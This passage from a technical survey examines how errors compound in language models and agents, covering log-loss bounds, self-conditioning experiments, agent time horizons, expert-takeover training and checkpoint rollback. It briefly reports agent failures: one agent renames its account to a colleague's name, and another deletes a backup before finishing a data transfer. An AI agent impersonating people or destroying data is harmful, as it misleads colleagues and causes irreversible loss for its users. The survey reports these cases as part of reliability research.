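These dynamics are simpler than a robot's because they are deterministic and fully known. But if two texts differ in one token, they still differ in it a thousand tokens later, so the gap cannot shrink under any distance that counts differing tokens, and no decay rate below 1 exists. A robot arm's built-in controller may remove a disturbance without help from the policy, whereas a mistake in text loses its influence only if the model stops responding to it, writes a correction, or no longer has that part of the text in its input.

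### Log loss and the best available model

The log-loss theorem does not require stability, so it applies to text directly. A language model also uses the same weights at every position, as the theorem's horizon-free form requires. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the consequence as

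average score of the model's texts ≥ average score of the expert's texts − D,

where D is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions of whole texts. With n training texts, D² falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the texts are. Foster and colleagues also ran simplified tests on text generation, where performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut than for the walker and the Atari game.

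The theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful for a model of limited size that learns from much of the internet, or for a small student that copies a much stronger teacher. If the assumption fails, length can matter a great deal, as a choice between two imperfect models shows.

Training on log loss can select the model that gets more answers wrong, because the loss adds up over every token, while a single wrong token is enough to spoil an answer. Suppose the expert gives one fixed answer of 1,000 tokens to each prompt. Model A matches the expert exactly except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.5. Model B gives one correct token in every answer a probability of 0.6 and matches the expert on the rest. A therefore spoils about one answer in a thousand, and B spoils 40 per cent of them. A's log loss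 on the rare prompts is 1,000 × ln 2, or 693, which averages 0.69 over all prompts. B's average is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, so training selects B. If the answers were 100 tokens long, A's average would be 0.07 and training would select A.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect with an approximation factor F:

D²(trained model) ≤ F·D²(best available model) + a term that vanishes with more data.

For log loss, F is of order T·log(W)/δ, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's and a candidate's probability for the same token, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Two changes improve this. Training several models on separate parts of the data, then choosing among them by comparing whole texts, removes the division by δ. If the expert is a model, the loss can mix a little of the expert's probability into the student's, which replaces W with a quantity that depends only on T and the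 amount of data.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in the worst case F is still at least of order T for any method that chooses the rule for each position using only the expert's rules up to that position and its own earlier choices. Such methods include minimising a loss that sums one term per token, provided each position has its own parameters, but real language models share parameters across positions. In the proof's example, the best available model is also very close to the expert, with D² equal to 2^(−T), or about 10^(−30) for 100 tokens. The theorem therefore shows that no such loss avoids the factor T in every case, but not that current models incur the full factor.

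A method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, keeps F constant. It compares two candidates by the ratio R of the probabilities they give to a whole training text, and scores the comparison as

τ(R) = (√(1/R) − 1) / (√(1/R) + 1).

This score always lies between −1 and 1, so a spoiled answer counts for about 1, whatever its length. In the example, the comparison favours A by 0.127 on almost every text and B by about 1 on one text in a thousand, so A wins easily.

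The method is hard to compute because it must find the strongest rival to each candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues studied simple models that compute next-token probabilities from a linear function of fixed features. Even for these models, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant F, under a standard cryptographic assumption. More computation can partly reduce F. With a vocabulary of two tokens, for any fixed K, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce F to about T/K.

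Block and colleagues showed with their erratic walker that factors other than misspecification can also cancel the benefit of a low training loss. Rohatgi and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that errors also grow in generated text. Text has no mechanics to magnify the effects of training noise, so the growth would have to come from the model's response to its own tokens.

### A one per cent error at every token

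The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a much simpler argument in 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

For e = 0.01, this is about 0.37 for 100 tokens (0.99^100) and about 0.00004 for 1,000 tokens (0.99^1000). It is the discrete-action case in which the clone never recovers.

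Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula with steps in place of tokens, and draw a more hopeful conclusion. With step accuracy p, the length at which the success rate falls to s is

ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 99 to 99.9 per cent lengthens the task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. If the model can represent a deterministic expert, the log-loss theorem limits the chance that it departs from the expert anywhere in a text, so the error per token, e, has to fall as the training texts get longer. The pessimistic argument assumes instead that e stays fixed as the number of tokens, n, grows.

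The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never repairs them. Independence matters less than it seems. The probability of a flawless answer is always

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_n),

where e_t is the chance of a mistake at token t after a flawless start. The trouble comes from replacing these numbers with one average. Suppose a tenth of all answers have an error rate of 10 per cent per token and the rest have none. The average rate is still 1 per cent, but 90 per cent of the 1,000-token answers are flawless.

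Agents show this kind of clustering. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on software and research tasks of different lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If the outcomes had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 per cent of the sets.

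A constant error rate is also implausible, because some tokens must be exact and others need not be. Wang and colleagues call the first kind bridges and the second kind gardens. Changing a plus to a minus can invalidate a derivation, while writing "great" instead of "excellent" rarely matters. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens are bridges, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the answer is right with probability 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent.

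To identify bridges, Wang and colleagues consider forcing one token and having the teacher write every other token. They measure how much this raises the student's disagreement with the teacher over the resulting text. Recoverability uses a similar handover but measures the harm to task performance.

The assumption that models never repair their mistakes is closer to true when a model works alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which their own checks are less likely to catch.

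A procedure around the model can supply the missing error correction. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating the steps of a long computation improved reliability more than shortening the context did. Its method then looks a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions, so that it can still correct local errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. With 99 per cent accuracy per call and no error correction, only 14 per cent of such runs would be flawless. The system made the exact arithmetic reliable by repeating each basic operation and comparing the results, which allowed it to catch many errors before they entered the state.

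### Mistakes in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested the premise of a constant rate directly. Their task requires no planning or prior knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total.

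The main tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors after 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95 per cent per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. When tested separately on looking up numbers and on adding pairs of numbers, the models made almost no errors, so the difficulty lay mainly in combining the two tasks while keeping track of the total.

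Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy to see whether the error rate changed. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy declined as runs went on, and because this measure counts each mistake only once, the decline means that the model was making new mistakes more often.

A model's accuracy could fall over a long task because its context grows longer or because that context contains its earlier errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers, varying the share of wrong ones from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

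Model size influenced the two effects differently. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But their accuracy still fell as errors filled the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that both results come from the same skill, since a model that is better at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of errors.

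Self-conditioning affects a run only after the first mistake, because the history contains no errors before then. It therefore cannot explain the early loss of flawless runs. If one mistake ruins the answer, only the error rate on a clean history matters. Self-conditioning matters when a task tolerates some mistakes or allows repairs, because it leads to more mistakes after the first. This resembles the lane example with g above 1, except that the deviation raises the chance of further errors instead of growing by itself.

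Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, and the system deleted old reasoning from the history, so either the training or the deletion could be responsible. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

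Other remedies had mixed results. Prompting the Gemma3 models to check their previous total at each turn improved accuracy at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained little and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved performance, and shorter windows worked better. A window adds forgetting to the dynamics by removing old outputs from the model's input, whereas ordinary text generation keeps them. This suits the task because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but in other tasks a window could remove essential facts.

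Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 processed no more than six. Among reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about 0.01 per cent per step, far below the 1 per cent in the example of LeCun's argument. However, adding up a list does not require working through it in order, so a future model might do well on this test without becoming better at long sequences.

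### Later tests of self-conditioning

Follow-up work in 2026 mostly changed the task instead of repeating the full experiment on the newest models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same sizes of Qwen3 but asked for a counter that increases by one at each step. The models kept the counter correctly where they had failed to keep the running sum, presumably because each update was much easier. Inserting blocks of unrelated text harmed the counter far more than the models' handling of the current item.

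*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that controlled edits to a model's own earlier statements changed how often its later ones were correct. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer had roughly twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten statements. Old errors therefore still affected later accuracy, as one would expect of dynamics in which the effect of an error never decays. Length again had a separate effect when the share of correct statements stayed the same.

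*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader problem in 11 proprietary and open models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 per cent, and the new reasoning often contained structurally similar errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect.

This limits what the Qwen3 result can show about reasoning models. In the running-sum task, a model could ignore its earlier answers and work from the list of words. A failed attempt at a difficult problem is harder to ignore because it may contain useful steps, and self-improvement methods have the model learn from it. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) instead compresses the history so that the model behaves as it would with a short context.

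### A half-life for agents

LeCun's formula reappears in the study of agents with human working time in place of tokens. METR reports a 50 per cent time horizon for each agent, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the agent completes half the time. This differs from the horizon T, which counts steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per human minute fitted METR's early results well. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, then

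success rate on tasks of length t = 2^(−t/h).

An agent would succeed on a quarter of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and on 80 per cent of tasks about a third as long as its horizon.

Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It adds an exponent k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

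The risk, or hazard, is constant when k is 1 and declines with task length when k is lower. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. The table shows the success rates (%) that each value implies.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/10 | 93 | 84 | 74 |
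| h | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4h | 6 | 20 | 31 |

The half-life model therefore underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones. As agents improved over the years, the hazard fell at every task length, but the exponent changed little.

METR's results do not determine how reliable agents are on short tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, although a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. With a horizon of 320 minutes, a constant hazard would imply 99 per cent success on tasks of up to 4.6 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would imply the same success rate only on tasks of up to 17 seconds. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull and, in Ord's comparison, gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull does. METR also warned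 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A deeper problem with reading these curves as a record of what happens during a task is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks, and a 30 per cent chance on the other half. Its success rate is 60 per cent on one-hour tasks, 45 per cent on two-hour tasks and 38 per cent on three-hour tasks. The chance of getting through the next hour seems to rise from 60 to 75 and then 84 per cent, although it never changes within any task, because the longer successes come mostly from the easier half.

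Zhao proves that the curve of success against length cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and proposes using repeated runs to find out. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. Both figures are 45 per cent in the example. More generally, if κ is the exponent within a task, then under Zhao's model

P(two runs of length t both succeed) = P(one run of length 2^(1/κ)·t succeeds).

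A value of 1/κ below 1 points to a rising hazard. In METR's older data, with pairs of runs from different batches, the 95 per cent interval for 1/κ lay entirely below 1 for each of the five leading models. In the 2026 version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

On balance, this evidence counts against a hazard that declines within tasks, but it rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data. Runs of the same task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must not change with task length, and a long task must behave like a short one that continues. The pattern could also arise if the time a task takes humans is only a loose measure of its difficulty for an agent. Observing the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum, would test this more directly.

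### Training on the model's own text

On-policy distillation reduces exposure bias by training the student on text that it has written itself. A stronger teacher reads this text and supplies its own probability for every token. Training then minimises the average, over the student's texts, of

Σ log(student's probability / teacher's probability),

summed over the tokens. The idea is the same as in DAgger, but the teacher is a program, so it can label thousands of tokens without tiring anyone.

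The gains can be large. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the average score of a student with 4 billion parameters rose from 38.9 to 55.3 across three mathematics competitions and two coding tests. The teacher scored 68.7.

The same paper shows a weakness in the analogy with DAgger, which assumes that the expert gives good labels wherever the clone ends up. When the teacher finished answers that a student had begun, its accuracy dropped rapidly towards the student's as the student's part grew longer. This is the handover in the definition of recoverability, and the result suggests that even an expert often cannot recover from a long stretch of flawed reasoning. Training on only the first 30 per cent of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30 per cent taught the student very little. Giving less weight to tokens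 that follow a large accumulated disagreement raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average from 55.3 to 57.1.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's difficulty reversed exposure bias, because the teacher reads text unlike its own. In their method, the student writes one reasoning step at a time, and the teacher scores each step by how probable it finds the tokens. The threshold for an acceptable score is lower where the teacher is uncertain, so harmless differences are accepted. When a step falls below the threshold, the system goes back to the last sound point before the sharpest drop in score, and the teacher continues from there. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, so it shows how to recover from an error, which a flawless answer would not. The method improved reasoning performance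 by about 3 per cent on average.

Training can also reduce exposure bias without using any text from the student. In their bridge and garden experiments, Wang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's text with a mixture of two targets, the single token the teacher chose and the teacher's probabilities for all tokens. The single token discourages risky alternatives at bridges, while the full probabilities preserve variety in gardens. Students trained on the mixture fit the teacher's text less closely than those trained on the probabilities alone, but the reduction in exposure bias more than made up for this. Versions that adjust the mixture during training outperformed on-policy methods across seven main teacher-student pairs, using about a tenth of the training resources.

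## Agents whose actions change what they observe

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer in a loop. At each turn, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software (the harness) runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. A mistake can therefore affect later turns in both of the ways that Spencer and colleagues described for vehicles. A wrong edit changes the files that the agent later reads and runs, and the record of the edit stays in the model's input. Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent can delete a file, start a program or send someone a message.

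### How far cloned agents drift

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured covariate shift in agents that repair software. In each task, the agent has up to 80 turns to find a bug in a codebase, edit the code and submit a patch. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two models trained to imitate it, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

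1. The expert and the students attempt ten randomly chosen tasks, with 50 runs per model.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector, converts the whole history up to each turn into 4,096 numbers.
3. For each turn, a program fits one Gaussian distribution to a group of ten student vectors and another to a group of ten expert vectors.
4. The program computes the distance between the two distributions and averages it over many pairs of groups.

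If m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two Gaussians and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, the distance, a form of the Fréchet distance, is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2·(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The distance between two distributions is zero when they coincide, and it grows as their centres move apart or their spreads diverge. For both students, the distance from the expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. The distance between random groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low throughout.

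This is good evidence that covariate shift grows over a run, even in students trained to imitate the expert, but weaker evidence that errors compound. Each vector covers the whole history, so a difference that arises at turn 12 still counts at turn 40, even if the student makes no further mistakes. Some differences may also be harmless, such as reading the same files in a different order. Later turns include only unfinished runs, which may be the ones going badly. Ten vectors also give a very rough estimate of a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, although the low distance between groups of expert runs suggests that the rough estimate did not cause the trend.

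### Letting the expert finish the run

DAgger would reduce this shift by having the expert label every turn of the student's runs. But running tests cannot identify bad labels to discard, because a single labelled turn does not show whether the bug would eventually be fixed. Lauffer and colleagues therefore let the student start each run and hand over to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert continues from the student's history, which is reformatted to suit it, and is not told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

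The training data includes only runs whose patch passes the tests, and the loss covers only the expert's turns. A filter also removes runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. The table shows how many of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified the larger student solved after different kinds of training.

| Additional training data | Solved (%) |
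|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
| With takeover runs, also training on the student's turns | 31.8 |
| With takeover runs, without the repetition filter | 36.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because their total number of runs is almost the same. Replacing about a third of the expert's full runs with takeovers led to 20 more solved problems. With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

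Training on the student's own turns removed almost all of the gain, even though every run in the data had ended in success. A run can pass the tests despite many poor decisions, and training then reinforces those decisions. The repetition filter removed less than 4 per cent of the runs, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. For the smaller student, tested on a different set of issues, takeovers raised the success rate from 13.3 to 17 per cent. Without the filter, the rate fell to 11 per cent.

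Lauffer and colleagues also compared early, middle and late takeovers in smaller training sets and obtained success rates of 31, 32.4 and 32.6 per cent. The lowest and highest rates differ by only eight problems, so the results are weak evidence that later takeovers teach more about recovery. One would expect them to, because they start from histories that are less like the expert's.

Drift was measured only in students trained on full expert runs, so it is unclear whether the takeovers helped by reducing it. The types of failure offer little evidence that they did. Among failed runs that never produced a patch, GPT-5 classed 50 per cent as stuck in a loop for students trained on 3,000 full expert runs, and 53.7 per cent for those trained on the best mixture. The method also lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, and as the student improves, the early turns of the recorded runs become less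 like its current behaviour. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new takeovers in several rounds.

### Old errors and fresh ones

Failure studies can help show whether long runs fail because an early error persists or because new errors keep arising. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthens tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of effective actions that could complete it, so a short task does not count as long when an agent repeatedly fails at it. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the study collected more than 3,100 runs from variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

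Success fell gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply at a length that differed between domains. If the risk of failure per subtask were constant, as in the half-life model, each added subtask would multiply the success rate by the same factor, so the largest losses in percentage points would come at the start. The observed curves instead suggest that the risk per subtask rose with task length, although this may be because the added subtasks were harder.

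The category for accumulated errors in their classification does not distinguish between an old error that persists and a new mistake made at each repetition. In one database example, an early table includes deleted records by mistake, and every later analysis reuses that table. In a web example from the same category, an agent repeats a click that has already failed, which is a new mistake each time.

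Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. They had Claude read each run in full and identify the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The typical fault appeared 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the typical gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept and reused the faulty information.

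A second, independent fault also contributed to the failure in 34 runs. Eight of these faults were crashes in the surrounding software, leaving 26 runs (27 per cent) with a fresh fault of another kind. Persistent faults were therefore much more common than fresh ones in this sample.

The sample contains only failed runs, however, so it cannot be used to estimate how often errors persist in general. It excludes any run in which an agent made an early mistake, repaired it and then succeeded. In 11 of the failed runs, Claude placed the fault later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, mostly because the agent had repaired the earlier error and then failed for another reason. No human checked Claude's annotations as a whole. In 52 of the 88 runs with human labels, the step Claude identified was within one step of the human label.

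Agents responded to a problem in 34 of these runs, by retrying, replanning or in some other way. The response usually changed the next action but left the false belief in place. Four of the responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it.

### Testing a stability bound on a coding agent

In a stable loop, execution error is at most C/(1 − ρ) times the error per step. Applying this bound to a coding agent requires a distance between states that reflects what matters for the task. Counting differing characters does not work, because changing one character, from a plus to a minus, may ruin a program, while renaming a variable can change thousands of characters without affecting what the program does.

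The strictest alternative sets the distance between two states to 0 if they are identical and to 1 otherwise. Like a model that writes text, an agent that keeps its full history cannot be stable by this measure, because once two histories differ, they never become identical again.

The difference in the number of tests that two codebases fail might be a more useful distance, but it can violate the one-step condition for stability, which requires a distance of zero to remain zero. Two codebases can fail the same tests even though one has lost a file that the agent will need later. Once the agent needs that file, their test results will differ without any new mistake.

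The bound also assumes that a small change in an action has a proportionate effect. On a Unix system, the command "rm -r logs/old" deletes one folder of old logs, but adding a space before the slash makes it delete the whole log folder. In an example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a database agent's only mistake was the order of its actions: it deleted the backup before finishing the data transfer. A designer can make the constant finite by setting the distance between any two different actions, and between any two different states, to 1, but then every mistake counts as equally large and the analysis again reduces to counting mismatches. Most commands are less dangerous than this worst case, since an agent spends many turns only reading files or running tests.

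Old errors must also fade, but a file stays the same until something changes it, and the record of a mistake stays in the model's input until the harness shortens the history. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The wrong name and the false belief both persisted. Errors in the history can also make further errors more likely, as the experiments on self-conditioning showed.

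An error that remains in an agent's history need not affect the result, however. If an agent breaks a function, sees a test fail and repairs the function, its history differs from that of a flawless run, but the final patch may be the same. Coding agents have an advantage over models that only generate text, because compilers and tests can reveal mistakes that a model would miss when rereading its own output. Whether an error has faded therefore has to be judged by its effect on later work, which is harder to measure than a difference between two histories.

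The takeover experiment provides some evidence on whether the expert can recover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 62.3 per cent of the tasks when it took over from the larger student, which completed 36 per cent alone. Some takeovers came so early that there was little to repair. On another 2,476 tasks, takeovers succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. Lauffer and colleagues describe these tasks as much harder, but without runs by the expert alone, it is impossible to tell how much the student's start contributed to the low success rate.

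Finishing a task is also a weaker property than stability, which requires the expert's runs to draw together after a disturbance. The low distance between groups of expert runs does not establish stability, because two large random groups from the same set of runs will look alike however far apart the individual runs are.

The version of the bound that uses on-expert error requires the student's own loop to be stable. That loop includes the harness as well as the model, and *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An adapted version of Goyal's robot test could measure this stability. An experimenter would copy the agent's files and history at some turn, introduce a small error into one copy, let the agent continue many times from both, and compare the results. None of the agent studies described here ran such a test. Even if the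 runs converged, the result would need careful interpretation, because both could be stuck repeating the same actions.

These objections do not affect the log-loss guarantee. However, the guarantee assumes that the student can represent the expert, and that assumption is as doubtful for these agents as for other small models that copy stronger ones. *The Horizon Gap* leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks.

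### Convergence in embedding space

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, looked for convergence in a much simpler loop, where each output of the model becomes its next input. In one loop, Tacheny prompted an 8-billion-parameter model to make a sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning exactly the same. In another, the prompt was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Each loop started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 steps.

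Tacheny measured the similarity between sentence embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1, calibrated to human judgements. Under the rewriting prompt, consecutive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original settled at about 0.75. An algorithm then searched for clusters, or stretches of the run in which the sentences stayed close together. It found five, two or one, depending on how tight a cluster had to be. Under the negation prompt, the similarity between consecutive sentences fluctuated between about 0.2 and 0.6, and the algorithm found no clusters.

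The experiment shows that, even with the same model, the prompt can determine whether a loop settles down or keeps wandering. It does not test incremental stability, because each prompt had only one starting sentence. Such a test would start runs from two different sentences and measure whether the gap between the runs shrinks. The evidence that the rewriting loop's outputs kept getting closer together is also mixed. Tacheny reports that the spread within clusters fell steadily, but under the strictest setting the spreads were 0.065, 0.040 and 0.040 for the first three clusters and 0.097 and 0.080 for the last two.

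The loop can also converge on a wrong result. The original sentence was about connecting "cultures and generations", but the final one had "cultures and time zones" instead. The loop settled on sentences about music bringing people together, but it replaced a reference to time with one to geography, despite the instruction to preserve the meaning.

Convergence only means that later outputs resemble each other. A model that answers "done" to every input converges after one step, even if it has not done the task. The problem may be worse for code, because a correct patch and a wrong one can differ by one character and have almost identical embeddings. Tacheny's loops also had no tools and kept only the latest sentence as history, so they cannot show how an agent responds to its own changes to a computer.

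### Treating the model's error as a disturbance

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey a different arrangement, in which a conventional controller runs a physical system and a language model only adjusts its settings. The model might choose a target position every few seconds, while the controller corrects deviations many times a second. If θ\* is the ideal setting and θ the one that the model chooses, then

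θ = θ\* + δ,

where δ is the model's error. Du and Chan assume that large errors are rare, so that the probability of an error above any size ε is at most β(ε). If the controller's output is Lipschitz in its settings with constant L, the error changes the control signal by at most L·‖δ‖. The language model then acts like any other disturbance, and a stable controller limits its effect.

In the lane example, suppose the language model chooses the line that the van should follow, and the controller removes a tenth of the remaining distance to that line at each step. If d(t) is now the van's distance from where it would be with the correct target, then

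d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) + 0.1·δ.

A target that is one metre off pushes the van 0.65 metres off course in ten steps. If the model then chooses the right target, another ten steps reduce the deviation to 0.23 metres. If the target stays wrong, the van settles one metre from the correct line. The controller is stable in both cases, but it cannot detect a wrong target.

Du and Chan call their result a design template rather than a theorem, and they acknowledge that language models lack the boundedness and Lipschitz continuity that analyses of learned controllers usually assume. A safety filter can supply the missing bound. If software rejects any target more than half a metre from the lane centre, and the correct target also lies within that range, the error cannot exceed one metre. Without a filter, rare errors become likely over a long run. If one call in 1,000 produces an error above the limit,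 and calls are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 calls is 63 per cent.

The model's input includes earlier measurements and its own earlier outputs, so a mistake can affect the next δ. This is a further difficulty because the template treats δ as coming from outside the loop. The same circularity weakened the bound based on the expert's stable loop.

The survey orders systems by how directly the language model acts. The guarantees are strongest when the model writes a controller in advance and engineers verify it before use. They are weaker when the model adjusts a verified controller while it runs, and weakest when the model chooses the actions itself. Du and Chan place agents that use external tools in this last group. A coding agent usually has no fast controller underneath it that would gradually undo a wrong command. A filter can block some commands, but it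 cannot make the effects of the commands it allows fade.

### Recoverability with a two-state model

Recoverability is a weaker requirement than stability because it limits the harm from a mistake rather than the distance between two runs. It doesn't require measuring how different two codebases are, and the history may keep a record of the mistake, as long as the task can still be completed with limited extra work. The earlier definition had the expert take over after the mistake, but an agent working alone has to repair its own mistakes, so in practice recoverability depends on how likely the agent is to succeed.

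The following model is an illustration with invented probabilities, not a description of any real agent. An agent is either on track or off track. When it is on track, it slips with probability 0.01 at each step. When it is off track, it gets back with probability 0.2 at each step. If p(t) is the probability of being on track at step t, then

p(t+1) = 0.99·p(t) + 0.2·(1 − p(t)) = 0.2 + 0.79·p(t).

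If the agent starts on track, this gives p(t) = 0.952 + 0.048·0.79^t, so it is on track about 95 per cent of the time however long the run is. In 1,000 steps, it spends an average of about 47 off track, compared with about 900 without repairs.

The result has the same form as the bound μTε for recoverable mistakes. The expected number of slips in 1,000 steps is at most 10, and each takes an average of five steps to repair, so the expected number of steps off track is at most 50. The model also has a kind of stability, since the influence of the starting state on p(t), the probability of being on track, is multiplied by 0.79 at each step. This is true even if the files and histories of individual runs never become the same again.

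Now suppose that one slip in ten is permanent, for example because the agent deletes the only copy of some data. About 0.1 per cent of on-track steps then make success impossible, and only 38 per cent of runs get through 1,000 steps without a permanent slip. The table shows the effect of changing one of the probabilities.

| Slip chance per step | Repair chance per step | Permanent share of slips | Runs without a permanent slip after 1,000 steps |
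|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 37% |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 91% |

Faster repair slightly lowers the survival rate of runs, because an agent that is on track more often has more chances to make a permanent mistake. Halving the slip rate raises survival, but reducing the permanent share of slips from one in ten to one in a hundred raises it much more.

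These probabilities probably vary in a real agent. Self-conditioning could make another slip more likely after the first, and some errors are much harder to notice than others. We cannot estimate the probabilities from the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, because estimating a repair rate also requires runs in which the repair worked. Deliberately introducing known errors and following every run to its end would give better estimates.

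### Checkpoints and rollback

Rollback can make some otherwise permanent mistakes repairable. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run.

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system records the model's context and the files in its workspace.
2. If the agent concludes that it can make no further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list that summarises what happened after each one.
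3. The agent writes a note about what it has learned, such as which ideas failed.
4. The system restores both the context and the files, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

Restoring both the files and the model's context is important. If only the files were restored, the context would still contain the false belief and describe changes that no longer existed. Restoring only the context would leave the agent with damaged files and no record of how they were damaged.

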